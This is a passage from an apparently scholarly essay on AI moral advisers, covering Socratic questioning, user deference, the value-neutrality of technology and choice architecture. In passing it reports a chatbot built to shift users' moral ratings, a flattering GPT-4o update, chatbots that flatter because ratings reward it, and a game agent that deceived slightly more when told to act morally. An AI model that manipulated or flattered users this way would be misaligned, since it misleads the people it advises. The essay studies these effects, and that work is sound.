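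Only the point about character directly concerns motives. Landes and colleagues give the example of someone who understands why they should give to charity but still spends the money on themselves. More questions would not obviously cure this weakness of will. Lara also sees the difficulty, and suggests that a convincing argument can arouse emotions and that people are more strongly motivated by conclusions they have worked for. This is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it.

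In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), participants discussed ethical problems in technology design in groups that included AI agents. Afterwards they were more aware of ethical issues and, to a lesser extent, better at reasoning about the consequences of a design. These outcomes are easier to measure than willingness to act on the issues participants noticed, and they don't show whether that willingness increased.

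Fileva's point about communities may be the strongest of the three for AI advisers, although it has little to do with motives. If one nurse defers to a colleague with poor judgement, other nurses may notice the mistake, but if they all defer to the same chatbot, there may be nobody left to notice when it is wrong. This risk grows with the number of people who use one system, even when its advice is better than most of them could reach alone.

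The evidence that an adviser's design affects how much users defer to it is mixed. Adam and colleagues found that people followed a biased model's instructions but not its flags, so the form of advice can matter. But adding reasons to a recommendation made no clear difference to its influence in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* or in Landes's later experiments with the AdviceAI chatbot. These results conflict with Landes and colleagues' description of an adviser that gives no reasons as an authority machine, which suggests that adding reasons should reduce deference. Makers who want users to think may therefore need a bigger change than adding an explanation.

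Replacing the verdict with a question is a bigger change, but Landes and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be enough. Most people would hear "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" as a judgement. A bold claim can also prompt thought if the user treats it as something to examine. The effect depends on the user's attitude to the adviser, which designers can influence but not control.

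It is also hard to give users the right attitude toward an adviser that asks questions. In another story about Sonja the biologist, Rahij jokingly asks whether she ran the right statistical tests, and she laughs it off. When Billy, who is trained in statistics, asks the same question, she has good reason to check. Landes and colleagues conclude that people must respect an adviser enough to take its questions seriously, but not so much that they accept whatever it seems to be suggesting.

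### The nurse's question answered in three ways

Now suppose the patient is safe and the nurse has until the end of her shift to decide. A directive reply might tell her to let her colleague know and then report the mistake through the hospital's incident system today. She could act on this immediately, but if she disagreed, she would have little to go on except her own doubts.

A balanced list might give three reasons for reporting the mistake: the hospital could find out how it happened, the patient may have a right to know, and the nurse could get into trouble for hiding it. It might then give three reasons against: the patient is fine, the colleague has learned her lesson, and a report could damage her career. Three reasons on each side make the decision look close. But if the hospital requires staff to report every medication error, that rule may outweigh all three reasons against reporting.

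The third reply is a series of questions. The table shows two series that an adviser could use.

| | Starting with patients | Starting with the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| First question | Could the same mistake happen to someone else? | How would you feel if someone reported you for a single slip? |
| Second question | What would the hospital need to know to prevent it? | Has your colleague made mistakes like this before? |
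| Third question | If you were the patient, would you want to know? | Could you deal with this by talking to her? |

All six questions are reasonable, and none contains a recommendation. Yet a nurse who answers the first series will probably end up thinking about reporting the error, and one who answers the second about having a private conversation. Neither series includes a question about whether she has a duty to report. An adviser could ask all six, but it would still have to choose which to ask first, and she might stop after two because a patient needs her.

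Questions can also contain assumptions. "How will you tell your colleague?" presupposes that the nurse will report her. "Is it relevant that the patient was unharmed?" sounds more open but still makes that fact prominent. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) suggests producing questions of this second kind from a system's explanations. If a medical program bases a recommendation mainly on one factor, it could ask the doctor whether focusing on that factor is right. The doctor can answer no, but the program has still directed the doctor's attention to it.

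Questions still differ from instructions, because the user can answer them with facts the adviser doesn't have. The nurse can answer that the mistake could not happen again because the hospital has since changed the labels on the drug, and then the first series of questions no longer leads to the conclusion it seemed to. An adviser that had simply told her what to do might never have learned about the new labels.

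### Koralus on questions and steering

If questions can lead people toward particular conclusions, an adviser could use them to manipulate people. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, tries to explain when a question leaves a person in charge of their own judgement. He begins by arguing that people now face more decisions than they can handle well, so they may need AI to act effectively. But if AI systems frame every choice, people's lives may increasingly reflect priorities that are not their own.

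Koralus is especially concerned about nudges, which predictably influence people's choices without removing any options. A government that puts warning labels on sugary drinks nudges everyone the same way, so people can discuss the policy and object to it. An AI system could nudge each person differently, and nobody would know what the others had seen. He also thinks people who make every decision using a central system's model of the world would have fewer chances to discover where that model is wrong.

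His alternative is an AI that works like a good philosophy tutor. In his example, a student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief, and the tutor asks her about someone who looks at a stopped watch that happens to show the right time. That person's belief about the time is true and justified, but most people conclude that it isn't knowledge. The student changes her mind because of her own judgment of the case, regardless of who thought of the question.

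Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A person's judgement is in equilibrium if they would still hold it after considering an appropriate range of questions. They need not consider every question, since that would be impossible. For example, someone in a hurry might order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and would make the same choice after an hour's thought. If the delivery app shows a large banner of today's most popular dishes, they may order one of those instead for fear of missing out. The banner removes no options, but it can lead them to a choice they would not endorse on reflection.

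On this account, the nurse's decision to stay silent is stable only if the nurse would stand by it after being asked whether another patient could be next. Koralus recognises that a sophist, who argues to win, can ask questions just as a philosopher does. He therefore requires the AI to seek the truth and to aim to help the user reach a stable judgement.

A tutor's opinions will still guide which questions she asks. Koralus accepts this, and says the tutor will at least make sure the student faces the questions her own view answers best. The student remains free to answer them differently, and may never find out what the tutor thinks. This is a good defence of the tutor's honesty, but her views still shape the discussion in a way the student may be unable to see.

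Koralus's main safeguard is to take central control away from any one company or government. Users would own and configure their AI systems, keep their conversations private, and choose between competing sets of questions developed by different communities of truth-seekers. This would make it harder for one company to steer everybody, but people could still choose a community that never asks the questions they would rather avoid. A nurse could pick one that always asks about staff careers and rarely about patients, and her judgement would be stable only because nobody had tested it properly.

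*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested a chatbot with the opposite aim. Its 53 participants rated how immoral various actions were and then discussed them with the chatbot, which had instructions to lower ratings above the middle of the scale and raise those below it. As the title indicates, the changes lasted. The participant's initial rating alone determined which way the chatbot pushed, because it had no position of its own on any of the actions.

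### Experiments with AI that asks questions

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 204 people judged whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. Some received explanations from an AI, some received the same kind of information as questions, and some received no feedback. In a medical example from Fischer and colleagues, an explanation might be "The patient has the flu because of a headache", and the question would be "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?"

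MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that people who received questions were significantly better at recognising logically flawed statements than either of the other groups, and that the questions also made people want to check the information against other sources.

The result is encouraging, but the task suited the method. "Does it follow?" points directly to the flaw in a bad argument, so the question is also a strong hint. In addition, Danry and colleagues compared the questioning with an AI that was always correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether questions protect people from a mistaken AI. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a design guidance page that recommends the technique, warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users.

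A larger study, *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026), measured how well 270 secondary-school pupils reasoned about how a community should respond to climate change, a decision with no single right answer. One group used an AI that asked Socratic questions, pressed them for evidence and raised objections, but would not make the decision for them. A second group did the same investigation with printed questions and help from a teacher. The third had ordinary lessons on the same material.

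All three groups improved on a test that scored seven steps of decision-making, from defining the problem to monitoring the results. The AI group improved most, with a large advantage over ordinary lessons and a moderate to large one over the printed questions. Its advantage was clearest in steps such as thinking of alternatives and considering the people affected. This makes sense, because printed questions can't be adjusted when a pupil forgets someone.

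Gousopoulos concludes that AI helps most when it questions users instead of giving them answers. His experiment cannot establish this, because no group used an AI that gave answers. It compared an AI that asked questions with questions on paper, so the benefit may come from individual feedback or from the AI's objections. He also assigned whole classes to each method, so differences between teachers or classes could explain part of the result. Within the AI group, pupils who checked the AI's claims more often improved more, but this may be because keen pupils both check more and improve more.

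Questions can also make people less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied clarifying questions, which an assistant asks to find out what the user wants before answering. The 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves or have someone do it.

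Two of the three answers each participant received broke a requirement in the instructions. For example, an answer might meet the user's request to have someone install the lock but schedule the work too late. Participants could find these mistakes just by comparing the answers with the instructions.

Those who had answered questions felt the assistant understood them better, and they were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing its answers, asked for fewer changes and accepted more answers unchanged, including wrong ones. Their general trust in the assistant did not change. Within this group, people accepted a mistake more often when it concerned a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. Having discussed the installation, they may have assumed the assistant had got everything about it right.

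Four in five participants had said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI, so people who consider themselves careful may still be susceptible to this effect. The experiment does not separate the influence of the questions from that of the personalised answers that followed, but ordinary assistants combine the two in the same way.

These questions asked people what they wanted, whereas Socratic questions ask why they believe something. They are much closer to those of Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, which would ask for a user's values and then make a recommendation. Landes and colleagues predicted that people who had set up such an adviser might feel that their moral work was done and defer to it. Zheng and colleagues found something similar with locks and flats. The nurse might trust a recommendation because she remembers telling the system that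 she values patient safety, and not notice that it doesn't account for the hospital's rules.

Fewer studies have measured whether people enjoy being questioned. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), satisfaction was slightly lower when AI asked questions about high-stakes decisions, but the difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.773). In a pilot described in *Critical Inker* (2026), seven people wrote short essays, four of them with a Socratic chatbot. One of the four liked that it "let me think for myself", and one complained that it asked a question the essay's next sentences already answered. Users of Chen and Gero's questioning chatbot, Elenchus, likewise felt more ownership but had to work harder.

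Fischer and colleagues sort Socratic questions into types, such as those that probe assumptions, reasons, implications and alternatives, but leave it to future research to test which ones help with a particular decision. Researchers also need to compare different orders of the same questions. Without such experiments, developers of questioning advisers have some evidence that questions can help, but very little about which ones to ask.

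### Users who see an expert or want an answer

Rodríguez-López and Rueda argue that SocrAI, a Socratic assistant, would itself be a moral expert. On one definition they use, a moral expert can be someone who helps people see more clearly what they have good moral reasons for doing, perhaps by questioning them, even without knowing what people should do. SocrAI would meet this definition, and they count that in its favour because people would have good reason to consult it. They don't think users would defer to it, because it would never tell them to do anything in particular.

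But users can defer to questions as well as instructions. Lara and Deckers's own examples include "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" and "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" Each question contains a claim, and a user who respects the assistant may accept it without checking. If SocrAI tells the nurse that she has contradicted herself, she may abandon her view even if her two statements are compatible. Users can also guess at a verdict from the questions they are asked. A nurse who hears three questions in a row about patient safety may decide that the machine wants her to report her colleague, and do so for that reason.

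Lara partly relies on this respect. He expects people to be more motivated by conclusions they had to debate with an expert to reach, and he thinks they would trust a machine's observations more than a human teacher's. To strengthen this trust, he would let users interrupt at any time to ask where the assistant got its information and what authority the source has. But users who trust the assistant more may also give in to it more easily. Asking about sources could help them catch factual errors, but it helps less when the assistant makes a logical mistake or asks a leading question that contains no factual claim to check.

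Many people would also prefer an answer. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal conflicts with the usual purpose of AI assistants, which is to make life easier. Lara admits that having one's beliefs questioned can be unpleasant, and that only people who already value self-examination will be willing to take part. If so, a Socratic adviser would mostly attract those who need it least. The people in Cheng and colleagues' study who asked chatbots for verdicts might switch to a chatbot that gives them.

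Some users want both guidance and an answer. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), participants preferred step-by-step guidance to an immediate answer, but one wanted "an option to see the answer, but not from the beginning". An adviser could ask the nurse a few questions, let her reach a provisional decision and then give its own opinion if she asked for it. She would then have her own view to compare with the adviser's, and could stop answering questions when she needed to act. But she might treat the adviser's opinion as the product of her own reflection and check it less carefully, as people did after answering Zheng and colleagues' questions. The adviser could reduce that risk by stating which of her answers its opinion depended on and what it had not asked about.

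## The argument that no design is neutral

An adviser that questions a nurse has to ask one question first, and one that lists considerations for her has to leave some out. Many people, including Landes and colleagues, conclude from observations like these that no design is neutral.

The claim that no design is neutral conflates the idea that artefacts embody values, so that a machine can itself be fair or racist, with the idea that designs influence what users think and do. Either can be true without the other. If a job website lists vacancies in random order, applicants may favour whichever comes first, although the order reflects no judgement about the jobs. And a chatbot built to promote saving might never persuade anybody to save.

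### Whether an artefact can embody values

The value-neutrality thesis is the view that artefacts carry no values and only their uses can be good or bad. One person may use a knife to commit murder and another may use it to peel an orange for someone who is starving, but on this view the knife itself is neither good nor bad. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has given the fullest defence of the thesis. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, sets out Pitt's argument in order to reject it (he is not the Miller who proposed evaluative AI):

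1. If an artefact embodies values in any significant sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefact.
2. Nobody can identify values empirically from an artefact.
3. So artefacts either embody no values or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt was responding to a famous story about bridges. Langdon Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, described about 200 low overpasses on Long Island, New York, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, the city's master builder Robert Moses made them low to keep twelve-foot buses off his parkways. Poor and black people normally travelled by bus, so the bridges helped keep them away from the public park at Jones Beach. Winner relied on a biography of Moses, and other scholars have since disputed the history.

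Even if the story is true, Pitt sees no prejudice in the bridges. The engineer's drawings give the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing in them shows that one number expresses a value while the other is only a measurement. At the site, he writes, "I see bricks and stones and pavement".

Miller replies that the first premise confuses a value's presence with people's ability to detect it. An archer can embody excellence even if a blind admirer of archery cannot recognise it in her. He adds that values in technology often work because people overlook them. A law against black visitors at the beach would probably have met opposition, but few drivers wonder about the height of a bridge. Likewise, many passers-by never notice that the high bars dividing a city bench into seats stop homeless people from sleeping on it.

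Against the second premise, Miller argues that people can find the values in a design by investigating. Designers sometimes write them down. The design documents for a computer game that taught girls to program, for example, listed autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. People can also ask what could explain an odd feature, which is how Winner began. Unplanned results provide clues too. An HP camera tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's, which suggested whose faces its makers had in mind. Pitt might object that this is reasoning and not observation, but Miller points out that scientific observation also needs interpretation.

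Miller then proposes a principle for when an artefact embodies a value. It does so if its function involves that value, it needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The bars on the bench meet this test if their only purpose is to prevent sleeping. If they also help older people to stand up, the principle no longer settles whether the bench embodies a value. Many features of a chatbot also have more than one possible justification. A friendly tone, for example, might serve to keep customers or to make medical information less frightening. The principle states only a sufficient condition, so failing the test does not show that a feature is neutral.

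Pitt can still object that the claim is trivial. All human decisions involve values, so saying that an engineer's decisions left values in a ceiling may add nothing. Miller answers that artefacts outlast the people who made them. The bridges kept excluding buses long after attitudes to segregation had changed, and rebuilding the New York subway for disabled passengers would be almost impossible.

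This reply is less convincing for chatbots because their makers can change them quickly. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o after three days. But software can also last. Miller notes that computers from the 1970s still controlled the American nuclear arsenal in 2016. A chatbot's reach may be a better reason to care about its values, because one decision about its training affects everyone who uses it.

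### Functions, intentions and costs

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees that Pitt is wrong but finds Miller's objections unconvincing. The blind admirer might recognise a good archer by other means, such as how the archer talks about the sport. Even if the admirer could not, Pitt's first premise requires only that somebody can identify the value. A programmer could discover from a social network's code that the network boosts its owner's posts, even though few other people could.

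Heyndels thinks Pitt's real mistake is to treat artefacts as merely physical objects. A complete list of a car battery's physical properties would not include what the battery is for or whether it is faulty. A proper description of an artefact has to mention functions and intentions, and researchers identify these all the time. Biologists work out what hearts do, and historians investigate why someone built a bridge. If people can discover that an artefact's function is to exclude the poor, they can discover the value it embodies.

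Some functions explain why an artefact exists or survives, and others are contributions it makes to a larger system. Either kind may be intended or unintended. People built sea dikes, for example, to protect themselves from floods. A totem pole may survive partly because it holds a group together, though no one intended that. The HP camera contributed to racial inequality, though apparently no one intended that either. On this account, a chatbot could have the unintended function of pleasing its users. If their ratings reward flattery, the fact that flattery pleases them helps explain why the model flatters, even if no developer intended it to.

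Winner also gave an example of a technology that harmed small farmers although nobody had plotted against them. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs.

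The philosopher David Morrow explains such cases without claiming that machines contain values. He argues that technology changes how easy different options are, according to an article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). A woman who lives three hours from New York goes to her local theatre until a fast train cuts the journey to under an hour and makes Broadway worth the trip. Making an option easier can also do harm when everyone takes it. Industrial fishing equipment helps each crew catch more, and together the crews may destroy the stock. Morrow holds that the crews' preferences are not bad in themselves, so the blame cannot lie entirely with the users.

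According to the article, that may not excuse the crews, since someone who knows that overfishing destroys the stock may deserve blame for joining in. The article adds that technology can also make good options easier, for example by helping to enforce fishing quotas. Morrow's account fits AI advisers well, because a chatbot greatly reduces the effort of getting a verdict, whatever the verdict is. That may be harmless for one person on one evening, but the effects could add up to the harm Fileva fears for communities whose members stop judging for themselves.

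None of this proves that every design embodies values. Pitt's thesis is that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so a single counterexample refutes it. As Heyndels says, critics of the thesis can accept that some technologies are value-free. The dispute about Moses matters less than it seems for the same reason, since even a possible racist bridge would refute the thesis. The claim that *no* design is neutral is much stronger than the one Pitt's critics have defended.

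### When the artefact itself gives advice

AI advisers are a harder case for Pitt than bridges are. He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates action. A bridge has no preferences and makes no decisions, so he can say that the values belonged to Moses. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) uses his definition to argue against him. An AI agent has a goal, ranks the available options by how well they serve it, and picks one. If values are what people use to rank options, there is good reason to say that a system that ranks them by honesty or fairness embodies those values.

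Swoboda and Lauwaert don't count a machine as an example just because it behaves well. A cash machine displays the correct balance, but it has no representation of honesty that it could use to compare options. Their examples are agents that other researchers tested on 134 text-based adventure games. An agent based on GPT-4 committed fewer wrongs of nearly every kind when instructed to behave morally, although it deceived slightly more.

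They describe the agents without moral instructions as "value-free". But those agents also ranked options, by how many achievements each would earn in the game, and so by the same reasoning embodied a value, though not a moral one.

Swoboda and Lauwaert's argument is about agents that act by themselves, but it also applies to advice. A chatbot that tells someone to turn down a job has ranked turning it down above accepting it. Pitt could still say that the ranking belongs to the developers, but this is less plausible than it was in Moses's case, because the developers have never heard of this user or this job and might disagree with the advice. The argument doesn't require a chatbot to have feelings or beliefs, since Swoboda and Lauwaert claim only that it performs the ranking. But the argument applies most clearly to directive advice, and a system that offers only information might seem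 to be exempt.

### Value judgements behind a description

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that it does not escape entirely. He asks whose values a decision expresses when someone makes it with the help of AI. His example is Susan, a recruiter with many applications for one job. If she read them all herself, her choice would reflect what she looks for: diversity, team spirit, specialist skills, and a good work ethic without workaholism.

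Susan is short of time, so she uses a program that ranks job applicants and recommends the promising ones. She understands roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a candidate's stated commitment to diversity. If she follows its recommendation, her decision rests partly on value judgements she has never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an "attributability gap". The decision is less Susan's own, even if the program has made no mistake and she would take the blame for a bad hire.

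In his view, Susan needs to know the program's values even if they happen to match hers. The makers could explain these values so that she can accept or reject them, or let her adjust them. They could also confine the program to facts and leave the evaluation to her, which is the aim of descriptive advice.

That would help, but Zeiser thinks that value judgements also enter into descriptions. Suppose a program labels some moles "potentially cancerous". The label recommends no treatment, and a doctor could remove the mole, keep an eye on it or leave it alone. But someone had to decide how likely cancer must be before the label appears. Zeiser draws here on the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued that the evidence people should require before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. In the simplest case, the program should apply the label when the probability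 of cancer, $p$, satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M},$$

where $C_F$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of missing a cancer. A developer who considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as a false alarm will set the threshold at 1/20, or 5%. One who considers it only four times as bad will set it at 20%. A mole with a 10% chance of being cancerous gets the label from the first developer's program and not from the second's, although both calculate the same probability.

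The makers could remove this judgement by displaying "10%" and letting the doctor decide what to do, but others would remain. Somebody still has to choose what the system should predict, which data it should learn from, and whether it must be equally accurate for different groups. Zeiser cites a study in which commercial programs that guess people's gender from photographs made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. Better training data would reduce those errors, but deciding which groups to balance is another value judgement.

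A description can rest on value judgements without favouring any of the user's options. The doctor may agree with the 5% threshold, or know about it and allow for it. Anyone who relies on a scientific study also depends on other people's value judgements. Zeiser accepts this and treats ownership as a matter of degree that depends on how well users understand a tool and how closely its values match their own. He thinks AI makes the problem worse because developers often make these judgements by intuition, and users have little chance of finding out how they were made.

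### The argument from choice architecture

The idea that designs inevitably influence users owes most to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. Their best-known example, in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), is a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could start the line with the food that is best for them, the food that would make them fattest, or the food she thinks they would choose on their own, or she could arrange everything at random. Whichever she chooses, some food has to come first, so the order will influence what customers take.

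Choice architecture is the way options are presented to someone choosing among them. The nudges that worry Koralus are a kind of choice architecture that steers people but leaves every option open. Sunstein (2024) counts satellite navigation as a nudge because it recommends a route but doesn't penalize drivers who ignore it. By that standard, a chatbot's recommendation is a nudge too.

Sunstein and Thaler collected evidence that arrangements can matter a great deal.

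| Decision | One arrangement | Another arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Joining an employer's pension plan | Employees must sign up: 49% join at first | Employees are in unless they opt out: 86% |
| Having a full right to sue under car insurance | Drivers must pay extra for it (New Jersey): about 20% have it | Drivers get it unless they give it up for a lower premium (Pennsylvania): 75% |
| Law students' median value for two extra weeks' holiday | They must buy it with lower pay: $6,000 | They have it and may sell it: $13,000 |

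Applied to AI advisers, the argument runs as follows:

1. An adviser must take some form.
2. Each form influences users compared with some other form.
3. No form has a privileged claim to count as zero influence.
4. So no form is neutral in its effect.

The first premise is hard to deny, because silence and refusal are forms too. Sunstein and Thaler argue that employers influence employees even by making each of them choose whether to join a pension plan, which some critics of defaults suggest as a way to avoid influence. Forced choice annoys people who would prefer not to choose, and it produces more enrolment than a plan people must sign up for but less than automatic enrolment. Similarly, a chatbot that makes users pick between a verdict and a list of considerations still influences them.

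The second premise is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is uneven. Krügel and colleagues found no detectable difference when they added a justification to moral advice, and Maier and colleagues found none when a chatbot advised donors. Such results can't prove that an effect is exactly zero, but they don't support the premise. Sunstein and Thaler limit their claim to decisions on which people lack firm preferences; no default, for example, would persuade most employees to save 99% of their income. They also mention settings in which people ignore the legal default.

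The wording of the premise also makes it too easy to satisfy. Almost any form of advice will influence users compared with *some* other form, such as an adviser that recommends the opposite, but two particular designs may have the same influence. If users decide the same way with either of two typefaces, nobody should object that a developer's choice between them favoured one side. Whether a design choice matters has to be established for each comparison.

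### What would count as no influence

The argument depends most on its third premise. A design is neutral in effect if it does not make any option more likely to be adopted, and judging that requires a baseline for comparison. If one arrangement had a special claim to be the baseline, designers could measure every other arrangement against it.

The most obvious baseline for neutrality is the user's unaided judgement. If 30% of people would take a job without advice and 30% take it after consulting a chatbot, the chatbot seems to have pushed people neither way overall. Experimenters often use this baseline. Adam and colleagues, for example, included groups that had no AI, as did Benk and Miller. The baseline shows what difference the adviser made, and it works well when people know what they want. Someone with a nut allergy, for instance, will avoid the peanut noodles wherever the cafeteria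 puts them.

But unaided judgement also depends on how a choice is presented. Sunstein and Thaler cite a study in which patients were far more likely to agree to an operation after hearing its survival rate than after hearing the equivalent death rate. The patients had no view of the operation independent of how it was described. Another study they discuss asked people what they would pay for a small reduction in their annual risk of dying on the road. When the questions started from £25, the most people would pay was £149; when they started from £75, the least was £232, so none of these figures can be taken as what people thought before they were asked.

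An experiment's control group isn't a neutral baseline, because its members read a case summary that somebody wrote. An unmodified chatbot can't stand in for unaided judgement either, because its developer has already trained it. Outside the laboratory, people without a chatbot may ask a relative or use a search engine, so there is no single unadvised group to compare chatbot users with.

This baseline also counts some useful information as a departure from neutrality. If a chatbot tells a tenant that her lease allows her to leave early, and she leaves, it has moved her away from her unaided judgement, though most people would still consider it neutral. An adviser that never changed what anyone did would be neutral by this measure, but it would be largely pointless.

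A second candidate, the judgement people would endorse on reflection, avoids that result. The tenant would presumably want to know the facts about her lease before deciding. Satellite navigation fits this standard well, because it helps drivers reach a destination they chose themselves. In another 2024 paper, Sunstein proposes that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", and Koralus's idea of a judgement that survives further questions is related.

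Sunstein admits that the test raises difficult questions. People may disapprove of an outcome before a nudge and like it afterwards. If the arrangement helped to create that preference, their satisfaction may only show that the arrangement worked. An employee enrolled automatically and one who never signed up could both be content with their savings. Reflection can also start from different places, depending on whether an adviser asks the nurse first about patients or about her colleague.

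Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, rejects the idea that each person has a perfectly rational chooser inside them whose verdict could settle such cases, but he accepts that some designs help people. For example, a car park exit gate that opens only after drivers take back their credit cards keeps careless drivers from leaving them behind. Hardly anyone wants to lose a credit card, so this design clearly meets the reflective standard. The standard is much less helpful when someone is deciding whether to leave a partner. It also tests whether an influence is welcome, not whether there is any influence.

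The remaining candidate for a neutral design is a random arrangement. If a chatbot lists two flats in random order, neither landlord gets a systematic advantage. Suppose that 36 of 100 users firmly prefer flat A, 24 firmly prefer flat B, and the other 40 choose whichever comes first. A gets 76 users if it always comes first, 36 if it always comes second, and 56 on average if the order is random. Randomising stops the company from using the order to favour either flat, but the same 40 users' choices still depend on which flat comes first.

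Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, raise further problems with choosing a design at random. It is hard to see what a random park layout would be, or how a doctor could randomise every aspect of explaining a diagnosis. A truly random arrangement could also be dangerous. For example, a cafeteria might give a prominent place to iron-enriched food, which can seriously harm people with a disorder that makes iron build up in the body. If the manager rules out harmful arrangements before choosing one at random, she is already steering her customers' choices.

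Randomising is also a poor way to make an AI adviser's content neutral. A program can shuffle a list of flats, but somebody must first decide which flats belong on it. Randomising the advice would be worse, since a chatbot that chose at random whether to recommend a doctor for a sick child would favour neither answer but would give terrible advice.

These failures support the premise that no form is the uniquely correct zero point, but they also show that the conclusion needs more careful wording. A passenger sitting on a train is still relative to the carriage and moving relative to the platform, and there is no further question about whether she is really moving. Similarly, a design can leave people's choices as they were without advice while changing them compared with a random order. The argument rules out absolute neutrality, but a design may still be neutral relative to a stated baseline,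 and an experiment can often test whether it is.

### Unavoidable influence and deliberate steering

Sunstein and Thaler defend nudging on the grounds that influence is inevitable. A cafeteria must put some food first, they argue, so it might as well be the food that makes people better off. Critics object that the inevitability of influence doesn't by itself justify intentional influence. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes a 2010 essay by the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible when nobody can avoid it. But they see an important difference between choices that someone shapes on purpose and choices that circumstances happen to shape. Even if both influences are equally strong, they argue, deliberate shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another".

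Hausman and Welch imagine that a government could make people brush their teeth by flashing a subliminal message during television programmes. They think this might threaten liberty more than fining drivers for not wearing a seat belt. A driver who fears the fine still weighs the options, whereas the message bypasses the viewer's judgement. Gingerich (2015) also quotes them as saying that attempts to undermine people's control over their own deliberation are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as open coercion.

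These critics don't object to every intervention. A cooling-off period after a purchase or a requirement to make an active choice can counteract hasty thinking without favouring an option. They also accept that a speaker may succeed because of a warm smile and not a sound argument, but trying to convince someone with facts still has a different aim from trying to exploit their inattention. On this view, a company that writes clear reasons and accidentally benefits from a confident tone is acting differently from one that picks the tone because it stops people checking.

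Ivanković and Moles agree that the original argument fails. Nobody has to be paternalistic, since the cafeteria manager could try to maximise profits instead. Nudging is avoidable too, because she could hide the desserts so well that finding them took real effort. Surroundings inevitably influence choices, but this point is trivial because opponents of nudging never denied it.

They think a narrower version of the argument holds. Carolyn, an expert manager, can predict reasonably well what customers will choose under each available arrangement, including the one she inherited. When a customer complains that she is manipulating him, she replies that whatever she does, including nothing, she will be selecting an arrangement whose effects she knows. Bill has studied the subject for a week and can predict the effect of only one trick. If he uses it, the customer has a fair complaint, because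 Bill could have chosen not to.

James, another expert, later takes over a cafeteria that staff happened to arrange almost exactly as Carolyn did, without knowing the effects. James knows the effects and leaves the arrangement in place. Ivanković and Moles see no significant moral difference between him and Carolyn. Once someone can reliably predict the effects, it hardly matters whether they created the arrangement or kept it. Customers can still object to what the arrangement promotes, because the argument doesn't favour healthy food over profitable food.

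The large AI companies increasingly resemble Carolyn. Like her, they can't predict what one person will do, but they can compare two versions of a chatbot across many users and measure which makes people return more often or accept more answers. A company that keeps the old version after such a test knows how it affects users, so it can no longer say that the effects simply happened. A small developer that adjusts a prompt without any data is closer to Bill, although even Bill could have chosen not to use his one trick.

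One objection to both versions of the argument is that people can resist influence. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell pointed to evidence that asking people for reasons weakens the effect of framing. Ivanković and Moles respond with the example of Jeff, a school pupil who reads posters in the cafeteria about how its layout affects him. He thinks carefully about lunch for a while, but stops noticing the posters when exams and his social life take up his attention. Because attention is limited, asking for reasons can protect some decisions but not all. Designers who want users to reflect therefore have to choose which decisions to ask them to reflect on.

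Careful reasoning does not fully protect people either. Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that nudges can be compatible with reasoning well, but that this is also dangerous, because a designer can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designer's ends. The personal arguments in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues could have worked this way, because a participant who thought hard about them might have reasoned her way to the ranking the researchers had assigned.

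Ivanković and Moles play down the importance of intentions when effects are predictable, but they leave partly open whether intentions matter. Suppose two companies make the same savings account the default in their financial chatbots, one because it suits most customers and the other because a bank pays for the placement. Today their customers end up with the same account, so one group may have little more reason to complain than the other. If a better account appears tomorrow, only the first company has a reason to switch. Users who know a maker's aim can therefore predict how its advice will change. A maker can also choose a neutral aim, even though it can't make the effects of its design absolutely neutral.

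## Partial forms of neutrality, and the rules developers and governments set

A company that promises a neutral chatbot could be promising several different things. The political philosopher John Rawls separated three of them in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he was writing about the state:

- **Neutrality of aim** means not intending to favour any option or viewpoint.
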